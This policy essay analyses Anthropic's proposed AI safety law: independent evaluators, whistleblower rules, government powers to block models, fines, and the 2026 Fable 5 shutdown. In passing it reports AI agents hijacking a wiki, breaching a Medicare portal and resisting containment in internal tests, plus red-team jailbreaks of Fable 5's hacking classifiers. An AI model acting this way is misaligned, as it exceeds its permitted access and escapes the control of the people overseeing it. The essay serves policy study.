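Two recent cases show where the security duties would apply. The first is the missing bioweapon filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms. The security program would have to cover trusted partners, and any outside party with access to a model with reduced safeguards would need security appropriate to that access. Those duties fit the case well, but Anthropic had overlooked the platforms, so a legal duty would have helped only if it had led someone to check them.

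The second case is the arrest of an OpenAI employee in October over a listening device. Federal authorities said the employee had communicated with a Saudi royal, according to a headline from ABC News. In November, the news site Ifeng reported that the employee had pleaded not guilty. If the accusation is true, this is the kind of insider threat that developers would have to guard against and test for. But OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights, according to TechSpot, so it would not have had to report the case as a critical safety incident. It is strange that Anthropic's text would require a developer to tell the Agency about weaknesses found by testing its own security, but not about an actual spy who didn't obtain the weights.

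### False statements and whistleblowers

Most of these duties depend on developers reporting truthfully what outsiders cannot see. Anthropic would prohibit "intentionally false or materially misleading statements" about compliance with the safety framework, required evaluations or required disclosures. California's ban is broader, covering any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, but it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. An honest mistake like Anthropic's February rating would probably not violate either rule.

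Employees are often the only people who can expose a false statement. Anthropic would require developers to give employees and contractors anonymous internal reporting channels, forbid retaliation against people who report in good faith, and ban contracts that restrict such reports. California's special protections for AI whistleblowers cover only employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and legislators removed contractors from the bill. New York's final law has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Including contractors matters because they work with models in places that a developer's own staff may overlook, as the August risk report showed.

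California's law gives the employees it does cover more help in court. Once an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. Anthropic's proposal has no equivalent provisions and otherwise relies on existing law.

It is also unclear whether the proposal would protect people who talk to the press. It covers reports to the Agency, federal authorities "or other appropriate recipients", and Congress would have to decide whether those recipients can include journalists. Unnamed OpenAI employees talked to Reuters after a swarm of the company's agents hijacked a German wiki site earlier in 2026. Nolan (2026) writes in Fortune that these employees had known about the hijacking for weeks, and that OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters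 had reported it.

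## Outside evaluators and how they would be kept independent

Whistleblowers can report only what they happen to see at work. Anthropic also wants outside evaluators to examine every covered developer regularly, because it thinks self-assessment is not enough.

### How a review would work

A covered developer would have to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment, and "regularly" after that. Anthropic doesn't specify an interval, but the evaluator's main job is to review the developer's latest risk report, and a new report is due at least every six months.

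The developer would give the evaluator unredacted copies of its latest risk report and system cards, along with access to its most capable models. The evaluator could also ask about the models, the safeguards and the likelihood of a catastrophe, and the developer would have to give "reasonable responses". The evaluator would then form its own view of the four risks and publish a review. In it, the evaluator would have to address whether the report gave enough information, whether its reasoning was rigorous, and whether the redactions were appropriate or hid something material. The evaluator would also have to state any disagreement with the report's key claims, especially about the level of each risk.

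Reviews of this kind already happen voluntarily. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has worked on risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February risk report. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. It thought the report's own evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticized for its sample size and framing, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". The review added little about the level of risk, but a regulator would have learned from it that the company's method was weak.

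The evaluator could not copy, keep or disclose confidential information, such as trade secrets, national security matters or a model's architecture, cost and size. It could generally publish anything else, including complaints about the developer's conduct during the review. Anthropic does not specify who decides whether a fact is confidential. If the developer decides, it can suppress an embarrassing finding by calling it proprietary, but an evaluator that makes the decision itself risks a lawsuit whenever the developer disagrees. Congress could have the Agency settle such disputes before publication.

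Evaluators would also need security to match the sensitivity of their access, which is a burden for a small nonprofit. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key to its account for public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses.

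### Testing or reviewing

In an essay published the same day, Amodei calls for models above a compute threshold to undergo "mandatory testing by a qualified third party". In the framework, by contrast, the developers run the required tests and the evaluator reviews their assessment. The evaluator would have to examine the models and could run its own tests, but Anthropic sets no minimum. The evaluator also wouldn't have to finish before a model goes on sale, which is odd if the system is based on aircraft certification.

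A reviewer can notice that a developer's biology tests look too easy, but someone has to run harder ones to find out what the model can do. Outside testing also has limits. Before the June launch, METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, using the kind of remote access that programmers have. METR (2026) reported that the tasks were too few and too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on information from Anthropic. A bill should therefore require both a review of the developer's internal evidence and some tests that the evaluator chooses.

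Amodei says a government agency could evaluate models itself, as the Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft, or the government could authorize and inspect private organizations that evaluate them against set standards. The second approach is known as "regulatory markets". Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a version of it in 2019, in which government would set the goals and companies would have to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator.

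Private evaluators can pay more than a government agency and change their methods faster, but a company buying its own oversight has reason to prefer a cheap and lenient evaluator. A government evaluator avoids that problem but would have to compete with AI companies for scarce experts and might come under political pressure. The framework starts with private evaluators and suggests that a government one could eventually supplement or replace them.

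### Evaluator shopping

Anthropic calls the search for a lenient evaluator "evaluator shopping" and lists several remedies. Government could license evaluators, who would have to certify their independence and might have to disclose their funding, shareholdings, board seats and employment. Cooling-off periods would make an evaluator's staff wait before taking a job with a developer, which would give them less reason to go easy on a future employer. Developers could pay into a common fund so that no evaluator depends on one customer. Agencies could also rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigor of their public reasoning, then assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high.

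Most of these remedies are only suggestions. The core rule forbids a financial interest in the developer and major conflicts of interest among the people doing the review, but it lets the developer choose the evaluator. It is unclear whether an ordinary fee would count as a financial interest.

Economists have tested some of these remedies on factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting plants had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants. The researchers picked 233 plants at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed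 fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a sample of the measurements, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations in response. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one.

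That last finding is evidence against licensing as a remedy. Gujarat already certified its auditors, and the same people lied or told the truth depending on who chose and paid them. Random assignment and pooled funding address that cause directly, so Congress should require them rather than leave them optional. However, the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how well either would work alone. Anthropic's list also includes nothing like the experiment's repeated measurements. A second evaluator could recheck a random sample of a review's testable claims, such as a claim that skilled testers had failed to get past a model's biology safeguards in 100 hours.

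The comparison is weaker where there is nothing to measure. Auditors can measure a chimney's emissions against a legal limit, but they have no equivalent measurement or limit for the risk of losing control of a model, and events might never expose a lenient review. Nobody could therefore pay evaluators for accuracy on that question. The Gujarat reforms would help against evaluators who shade their conclusions to please a client, but not against honest evaluators who all make the same mistake.

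### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The closest thing to a trial of Anthropic's proposal was METR's investigation of Anthropic itself. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR examined whether the company's AI progress had sped up and how much of the change was due to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work involved about two and a half full-time staff and 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of the internal data on offer, which included training metrics, computing power, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Anthropic could decline individual requests. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received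 the chance to try the unreleased models.

The terms improved during the year. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto publication of an earlier, lighter review but did not use it. In October the company gave six METR employees workspace and access much like its own staff's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic gave up the veto, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that it kept the right to require some redactions.

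METR published its findings on November 5. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is an index that combines many test scores. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If the pace has doubled, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old rate.

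Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep its confidential information from helping rival developers speed up. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions included the analysis of what might hold progress back. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. Anthropic has a serious reason for them, because publishing how to speed up AI research would increase one of the framework's own four risks. But Anthropic would also lose its lead, and an outsider can't tell how many of the redactions were made for safety rather than for business.

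METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. According to Brinsa, the public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

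The difference between 1.97 and 2 mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reads the findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) more cautiously calls it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July. Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

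This is good evidence for requiring outside review. The August report arguably passed Anthropic's own test of how much a public version must reveal, since METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but readers still got the wrong impression of how close the company was to its threshold. An evaluator who must examine the key claims and whether the information is adequate can catch this kind of problem.

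The episode also shows weaknesses in the proposal. METR's review came out almost four months after mid-July, the date its conclusion about the models applied to, and Anthropic proposes no deadline for reviews. The redacted evidence would probably have stayed secret under the framework too, since evaluators could not disclose confidential intellectual property. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. A simpler rule would be to send every unredacted review to the Agency, which might have to decide whether to restrict a model based on it, but Anthropic's proposal does not clearly provide for the Agency to receive unredacted copies.

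Anthropic also chose to invite a demanding evaluator, but a developer with more to hide could comply with the core rule by choosing a less demanding one.

### Whether there are enough evaluators

Anthropic admits in the framework that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist. METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks for one question at one company. Repeating that effort for four risks, twice a year, at the six American developers most likely to be covered would take roughly 1,300 person-weeks, or fewer than 30 people working full time. Even that many would be hard to find, because they need to understand frontier models, or virology, and have no ties to the companies. Long cooling-off periods would make recruiting harder, because many of the best candidates will want to work for a developer later.

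Demand for outside evaluators is already growing. Anthropic and other companies have pledged in a White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, but Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. Whether that is a "major conflict" would depend on how Congress defined the term.

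Six months is probably enough time for each large developer to sign a contract with an evaluator, but it is too short to develop the several qualified evaluators per risk that random assignment needs to be useful. If METR were the only one able to judge loss of control, it would be assigned every review of that risk. Congress could keep the six-month deadline for a first review and start funding a government evaluator immediately, rather than later as Anthropic suggests.

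## How a government could block a model

The Agency would use the developers' reports and the evaluators' reviews to decide whether to act against a model. Anthropic wants the Agency to have some power to stop or discourage the use of models that could cause a catastrophe. In its companion summary, the company asks for more authority than current law or the bills then before Congress would provide.

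Anthropic wants some enforcement provisions, such as the ban on false statements, in any version of the law. For the power to block a model, it offers "possible approaches" that lawmakers could combine, perhaps starting with a light version and strengthening it as models improve. Two governments could therefore follow the framework and pass very different laws. One might let its regulator take a model off the market overnight, while the other might require the regulator to persuade a judge first.

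### Violations, remedies and safeguards

The Agency would read the system cards, risk reports and evaluators' reviews and look for any of four violations:

1. A required system card, risk report or independent evaluation is incomplete or unpublished.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that the models, "as deployed", pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm in one of the four risk categories, even with their safeguards.

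Only the last of these is about danger, and a finding by either the developer or the evaluator is enough. A developer therefore can't cancel out a critical review with a reassuring report of its own. But a developer that reported a significant risk would be providing evidence against itself, so the people who write risk reports would have a reason to use milder words.

After finding a violation, the Agency could seek three remedies. It could fine a developer for deploying a model without adequately reducing the risks. It could forbid the developer to deploy further covered models until it corrects the violation. In extreme cases, it could make the developer restrict the use of a model that is already available.

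The ban on further deployments would probably be the most useful remedy for everyday violations, because a company with a new model ready to sell will not want a missing report to delay the release. But since the ban applies to future models, only the restriction on existing models would deal with a dangerous one already in use.

Anthropic also suggests three safeguards against abuse. The first is court enforcement, which would require the Agency to sue to obtain a remedy. For imminent catastrophic risks, lawmakers could speed up the lawsuit or allow a provisional remedy that lapses after a set period unless a court upholds it. The second is limited discretion, which would let the Agency act only on the four violations, not on its own assessment of the risk. The third is equal treatment, which would require the Agency to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and developers could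 challenge its remedies through fast judicial review.

### One dangerous model under two laws

Suppose Alder, the fictional start-up, releases a model called Kestrel. Under the light version of the law, the Agency must sue and wait for a judgment before it can block Kestrel. Under the strong version, it can order the block immediately, and a court has 60 days to review the order.

| Date | Light version | Strong version |
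|---|---|---|
| January 10 | Alder releases Kestrel with a system card that rates the biological risk as low | Same |
| March 1 | Alder's risk report repeats the rating | Same |
| April 15 | The evaluator reports that testers got past the safeguards and received serious help with making a dangerous virus | Same |
| April 22 | The Agency finds a violation and sues | The Agency finds a violation and orders Alder to withdraw Kestrel |
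| June 21 | The case continues and Kestrel stays on sale | The court upholds the order |
| September 30 | The court rules against Alder, which withdraws Kestrel | Kestrel is still off the market |

Under the light version, a judge decides, and the public can use Kestrel for 168 days after the evaluator's warning. Under the strong version, the Agency decides, and the public can use it for seven days.

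The light version can fail because the case takes too long, or because a judge with no training in virology believes the wrong experts. An Agency with few lawyers might also decide not to sue a rich company. The case need not take until September, since American courts can issue temporary orders within days in urgent cases. Anthropic's provisional remedies would also help, but only for "imminent" risks, a term the company does not define. Mowshowitz asked what the term would mean in practice, since the government had just forced Fable 5 offline at 90 minutes' notice when, in his view, there was no imminent risk.

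The strong version can fail in the opposite direction. If the testers had accidentally used a copy of Kestrel without its public safeguards, Alder would lose two months of sales, and some customers for good, before a court lifted the order. An administration that disliked Alder could also look for a procedural violation and exploit it. Mowshowitz doubts any rule can prevent such abuse in a fast-moving situation if the people in power want to commit it.

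For biological risks, the strong version with a short deadline for the court still seems better, because the harm to a pandemic's victims can't be undone, while Alder can recover from two lost months. The choice is harder for cyber risks, because withdrawing a model that is good at finding software flaws also takes it away from the people who fix them.

Acting quickly after the warning solves only part of the problem. Even in the strong version, Kestrel is on sale for 102 days, 95 of them before the evaluator publishes anything. For open-weight models, a government needs to act before the release. If Alder had posted Kestrel's weights online in January, the April order would have been nearly useless, because Alder could not have taken back the copies people had already downloaded.

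### When only the Agency is worried

Now suppose the evaluator agrees with Alder that Kestrel's risk is acceptable. Scientists at a national laboratory then test the model for the Agency and conclude that it could help a small group start an epidemic.

If Congress has limited the Agency's discretion, the Agency cannot act on that conclusion, because the fourth violation requires a finding by the developer or the evaluator and neither has made one. This holds whether the rest of the law is light or strong.

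The Agency could try to get around this by arguing that the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time, which would sometimes be true. But if a competent evaluator had full access and reached the wrong answer, the argument would be a pretext, and a court should reject it. The Agency's only other option would be to share its results with the evaluator and hope for a revised review.

Anthropic has a good reason for offering this safeguard, since it would stop officials from inventing a danger to punish a company. Amodei likewise wants the government to judge a model's risks "in light of third-party assessment". But a private evaluator's mistake would bind the government. Officials may also know things the evaluator doesn't, for example from secret intelligence about a terrorist group trying to use the model. Under limited discretion, they could not use that knowledge to justify a remedy.

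Limited discretion also conflicts with equal treatment. Suppose Dogwood, a rival of Alder's, sells a model with the same abilities and safeguards as Kestrel but has hired a more lenient evaluator. If Alder's evaluator reports a significant risk and Dogwood's does not, the Agency can act only against Alder, even though it is supposed to hold both models to the same standards. Alder might win a court challenge on that ground, and it would have a reason to hire Dogwood's evaluator next time.

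Congress could fix most of this by letting the Agency order a second evaluation, from an evaluator it chooses, whenever government tests reveal a serious danger. A provisional restriction could apply in the meantime. The Agency would still need an outside evaluator to agree before it could impose a lasting restriction, but the first evaluator's conclusion would no longer be final.

Anthropic suggests that a government body might eventually do the evaluations. This would also solve the problem, since the government's finding would then count as the independent one. But if the same Agency both judged the risk and imposed the remedy, the limits on its discretion would no longer restrain it much.

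### The light version as a bill

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team, called it "a translation of those ideas into legislative language", referring to the June framework. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as adding that the draft did not include everything Anthropic would ultimately like to see in law.

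The draft's power to block a model resembles the light version but has extra limits. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that an evaluator who found a catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. Commerce would then have to present its evidence to a federal judge in Washington. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) gives the standard as an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

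That standard would make Kestrel harder to stop. Under the June framework, the evaluator's finding of a significant risk is itself the violation. Under the draft, Commerce would also have to show that the harm is imminent. A model that can help someone make a virus may be available for a year before anyone tries, and the government will rarely know when someone is about to.

The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). Courts normally give some weight to an agency's technical findings, so this is a real restriction. The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft has no matching instruction to consider the harm from not blocking the model. Commerce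 would surely base its case on that harm, but the one-sided instruction could still tip a close decision toward the developer.

In one respect, the draft may give the government more discretion than the June framework does. Hashim describes Commerce as making its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings, which an agency with limited discretion could not do. Commerce might therefore be able to act on the national laboratory's tests of Kestrel if it could convince the judge.

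### Aircraft, drugs and cars

Amodei compares frontier models with cars, airplanes and drugs, but the comparison is imprecise because American law treats the three differently. A manufacturer needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before a new type of airliner can carry passengers. A drug company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration before it can sell a new drug. In both cases the company has to prove that its product meets the standard, and it can't sell the product while the regulator is deciding.

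Carmakers, by contrast, certify for themselves that a new car meets federal safety standards and then start selling it. The government can test cars afterwards and order a recall.

The framework most closely resembles the rules for cars. Alder would not need anyone's permission to launch Kestrel, and the Agency would have to find a violation to stop it. Even the car regulator has written safety standards and the freedom to act on its own tests, both of which the Agency might lack. Anthropic does not define "significant risk", and there is no accepted measure of how much help with virology is too much.

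The framework contains no general approval step before launch. Mowshowitz reads the plan as "a prior restraint licensing regime beyond some compute threshold", but he was commenting on Amodei's essay, which says that the release of models should be "blocked or reversed" if they do not meet high safety standards. His reading of the essay is fair.

A developer would face something like a licensing requirement only after a violation, when it must correct the fault before deploying another covered model. Anthropic does not specify who decides whether the developer has corrected it. If the Agency does, the developer would in effect need permission to deploy its next covered model.

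A general approval step would have closed the 95-day gap in the Kestrel example and dealt with open weights. It would also let officials delay every important launch, for good or bad reasons. Amodei is well aware of such delays in medicine. In the same essay, he complains that a drug candidate typically needs seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process and warns that AI will overload the system.

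Certification does not guarantee safety either. The FAA delegated much of the certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA then grounded the rest, later than regulators in many other countries did, but it did not need Boeing or a private evaluator to agree that the plane was dangerous. Under limited discretion, the Agency could block a model only if the developer or a private evaluator agreed that the model was dangerous.

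A short mandatory wait might be a better compromise than full licensing. The June executive order already lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of early access. Congress could require a similar period for any model materially more capable than its predecessors, and a longer one for open-weight models. If the Agency found nothing wrong by the deadline, the developer could go ahead.

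### What the fines could amount to

Anthropic wants civil penalties to increase with repeated violations and with a developer's global annual revenue. It applies this rule to penalties for procedural failures, such as not running a required evaluation, but does not specify whether the rule also covers fines for deploying a dangerous model. It also does not give a percentage, which makes the proposal hard to judge.

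Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in a securities filing, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. A fine of 1% of annual revenue would be about $680 million, while the maximum fine for a first violation of New York's RAISE Act is $1 million, equal to about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue.

The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On turnover of $68 billion, a 3% fine would be just over $2 billion. But the EU uses turnover from the preceding financial year, and for a company growing this quickly, the choice of year can matter more than the percentage. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. At that annual rate, a 3% fine would be $168 million, about a twelfth as much. An American law should at least use revenue from the latest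 four quarters.

Revenue is also a poor basis for fining a company like Alder, which spends $2 billion a year on AI research but earns only $40 million. A fine of 1% of revenue would cost it $400,000. A maximum fine of at least €15 million, as in the EU, would help a little, but that is still less than 1% of Alder's research budget. Since Anthropic's coverage test counts either revenue or research spending, fines could be based on whichever is larger.

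Whether a 1% fine would deter a large developer depends on what it could gain. Suppose a company with Anthropic's revenue expects to earn an extra $2 billion by launching a risky model before its rivals, and sees a one in four chance of a fine. A 1% fine would have an expected cost of $170 million. To outweigh the gain, the fine would have to exceed $8 billion, or about 12% of annual revenue. Mowshowitz argues more generally that fines would have to be big if the government relied on them alone.

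No fine will deter a developer that believes its dangerous model is safe. Alder may well have believed its own system card. Fines are better suited to late reports and skipped tests, where the developer knows what it has failed to do.

### Models that never leave the company

A developer barred from selling a model might still use it internally. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, doubted that the blocking power would cover internal deployment. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic's proposals "entirely ignore" the internal development and deployment of frontier models.

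Oversight under the framework would extend beyond released models. The required risk reports would cover some internal models, the definition of catastrophic risk includes the development, storage and use of a model, and the evaluator could also get access to unreleased models.

The framework doesn't make clear whether the fourth violation and the remedies apply to a model used only inside the company. The violation concerns models "as deployed", and the framework elsewhere refers to models that a developer "deploys internally". A government lawyer could therefore argue that "as deployed" includes use by the company's own staff, and that the power to restrict "usage of, and access to" a model does too. Alder's lawyer would reply that the power exists to block releases, and that Anthropic mentions internal use explicitly where it wants to include it. Both readings are reasonable, so the first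 order against an internal model would probably end in a lawsuit over which is correct.

The reporting schedule leaves another gap. Suppose Alder finishes Osprey, a stronger model than Kestrel, the day after publishing a risk report. It gives Osprey to its researchers and uses thousands of copies to help design the next model. Alder doesn't have to publish a system card for Osprey, because it hasn't released the model to the public, and its next risk report isn't due for six months. By then Osprey may have helped to build its successor. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes that whenever developers start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, they write a report and argue that the model is safe to deploy.

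A government's ability to block a model matters more now than it did in June. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources said the models were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. People at the companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

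The sources are anonymous and the report includes no test results, so outsiders can't tell how serious the failures were. But some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years. Mills also attributes the attack on Hugging Face to unreleased models. A ban on release would not have prevented that attack or stopped OpenAI's internal agent from breaching the Medicare portal.

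An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". That is a good argument for amending the company's own framework. If a government could block only releases, a developer that had spent billions on a model it could not sell could have more reason to use it internally, where fewer outsiders would see what it did.

The October draft does not clearly fix this. According to TechSpot, the judge would decide whether to stop a model's release, and no other federal agency could suspend its development, deployment or internal use. If that is all the draft provides, it would bar other agencies from suspending internal use without giving Commerce the power to do so. But Hashim says the draft includes some ways to handle containment failures and automated AI research, so the gap may be smaller than it appears.

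Congress could define deployment to include internal use beyond a small group of safety testers, and require a risk report before that use begins. Enforcement would be harder than for a public product, because anyone can check whether Kestrel is still on sale, but the Agency would need inspectors or evaluators inside Alder to know whether its researchers had stopped using Osprey. The June framework also would not let the government stop Alder from training an even stronger model. Amodei addressed that gap in the fall. He first called for democratic governments and industry to control the pace of AI together, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* then proposed speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

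## The government order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the US government used export control law to block two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two days earlier, Anthropic had proposed ways for a government to block dangerous models. The government gave the company less than a day's warning and withdrew the order 18 days after issuing it.

### The launch on June 9

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Mythos 5 went only to Project Glasswing partners and lacked the cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a small detector in Fable 5 checks the model's internal activity for signs of hacking and passes anything suspicious to a second AI system, which decides whether to block it. If it does, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, distillation attempts, and work on building frontier models.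 In its launch post, Anthropic reported that the classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions and would sometimes catch harmless requests.

Without its safeguards, the model is far better at hacking than Opus 4.8. In a test on part of the Firefox browser with some defenses removed, Mythos 5 built a full working attack in 88% of attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. A user who could get past all of Fable's classifiers would have roughly Mythos 5's hacking ability.

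Anthropic and outside testers therefore tried to break the safeguards before the launch. An automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8. In a public contest, about 100,000 attempts produced only two jailbreaks, each of which worked on a single task. None produced a universal jailbreak, which unlocks most or all hacking tasks at once. But the contestants attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5, and they could not automate their attacks as a serious criminal would.

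The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, got further. Within a few hours, its testers got Fable 5 to answer single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack. They were still trying to get it to complete a long attack when Anthropic released the model.

### Whether the launch fitted the proposals

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out how quickly Anthropic had gone from holding back Mythos-level models to selling one. The next day, Anthropic asked for tougher rules.

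A reasonable defense of this is that a company can want stricter rules for everyone and still compete under the current ones, since a developer that holds back alone loses customers without making the public much safer. Anthropic also did much of what its framework would require. It published a system card and gave outsiders access, and the framework would not have made it wait for anyone's approval. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government about the launch several times and heard no objection.

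Anthropic released Fable 5 while the British testers were still making progress against it. In the launch post, Anthropic described its priority as releasing Fable safely "as soon as we could", and the company had just filed to sell shares. The timing of the release is a better objection than a general charge of hypocrisy, because Anthropic didn't need a new law to wait a few weeks for its own outside testers to finish.

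### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

The warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and obtained information about software flaws that the model should have withheld. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on June 11 during a scheduled call with White House officials about another matter. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom he spoke to the same day.

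Other news organizations traced the warning to Amazon. A Reuters source cited in Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* said Jassy was one of several technology leaders who had raised concerns. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies called officials. Amazon said only that governments often ask its advice on security, but Anthropic confirmed on June 30 that the Amazon researchers' report had led to the order. Amazon's reason for testing the model is less clear, though Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico source who said the government had asked for feedback.

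Anthropic and the administration disagree about what happened on June 12. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat it did not describe. Officials told reporters they had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to act. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Both accounts could be true if officials asked for a withdrawal in the morning but did not mention a national security threat until the afternoon.

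At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. American export law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the requirement also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone.

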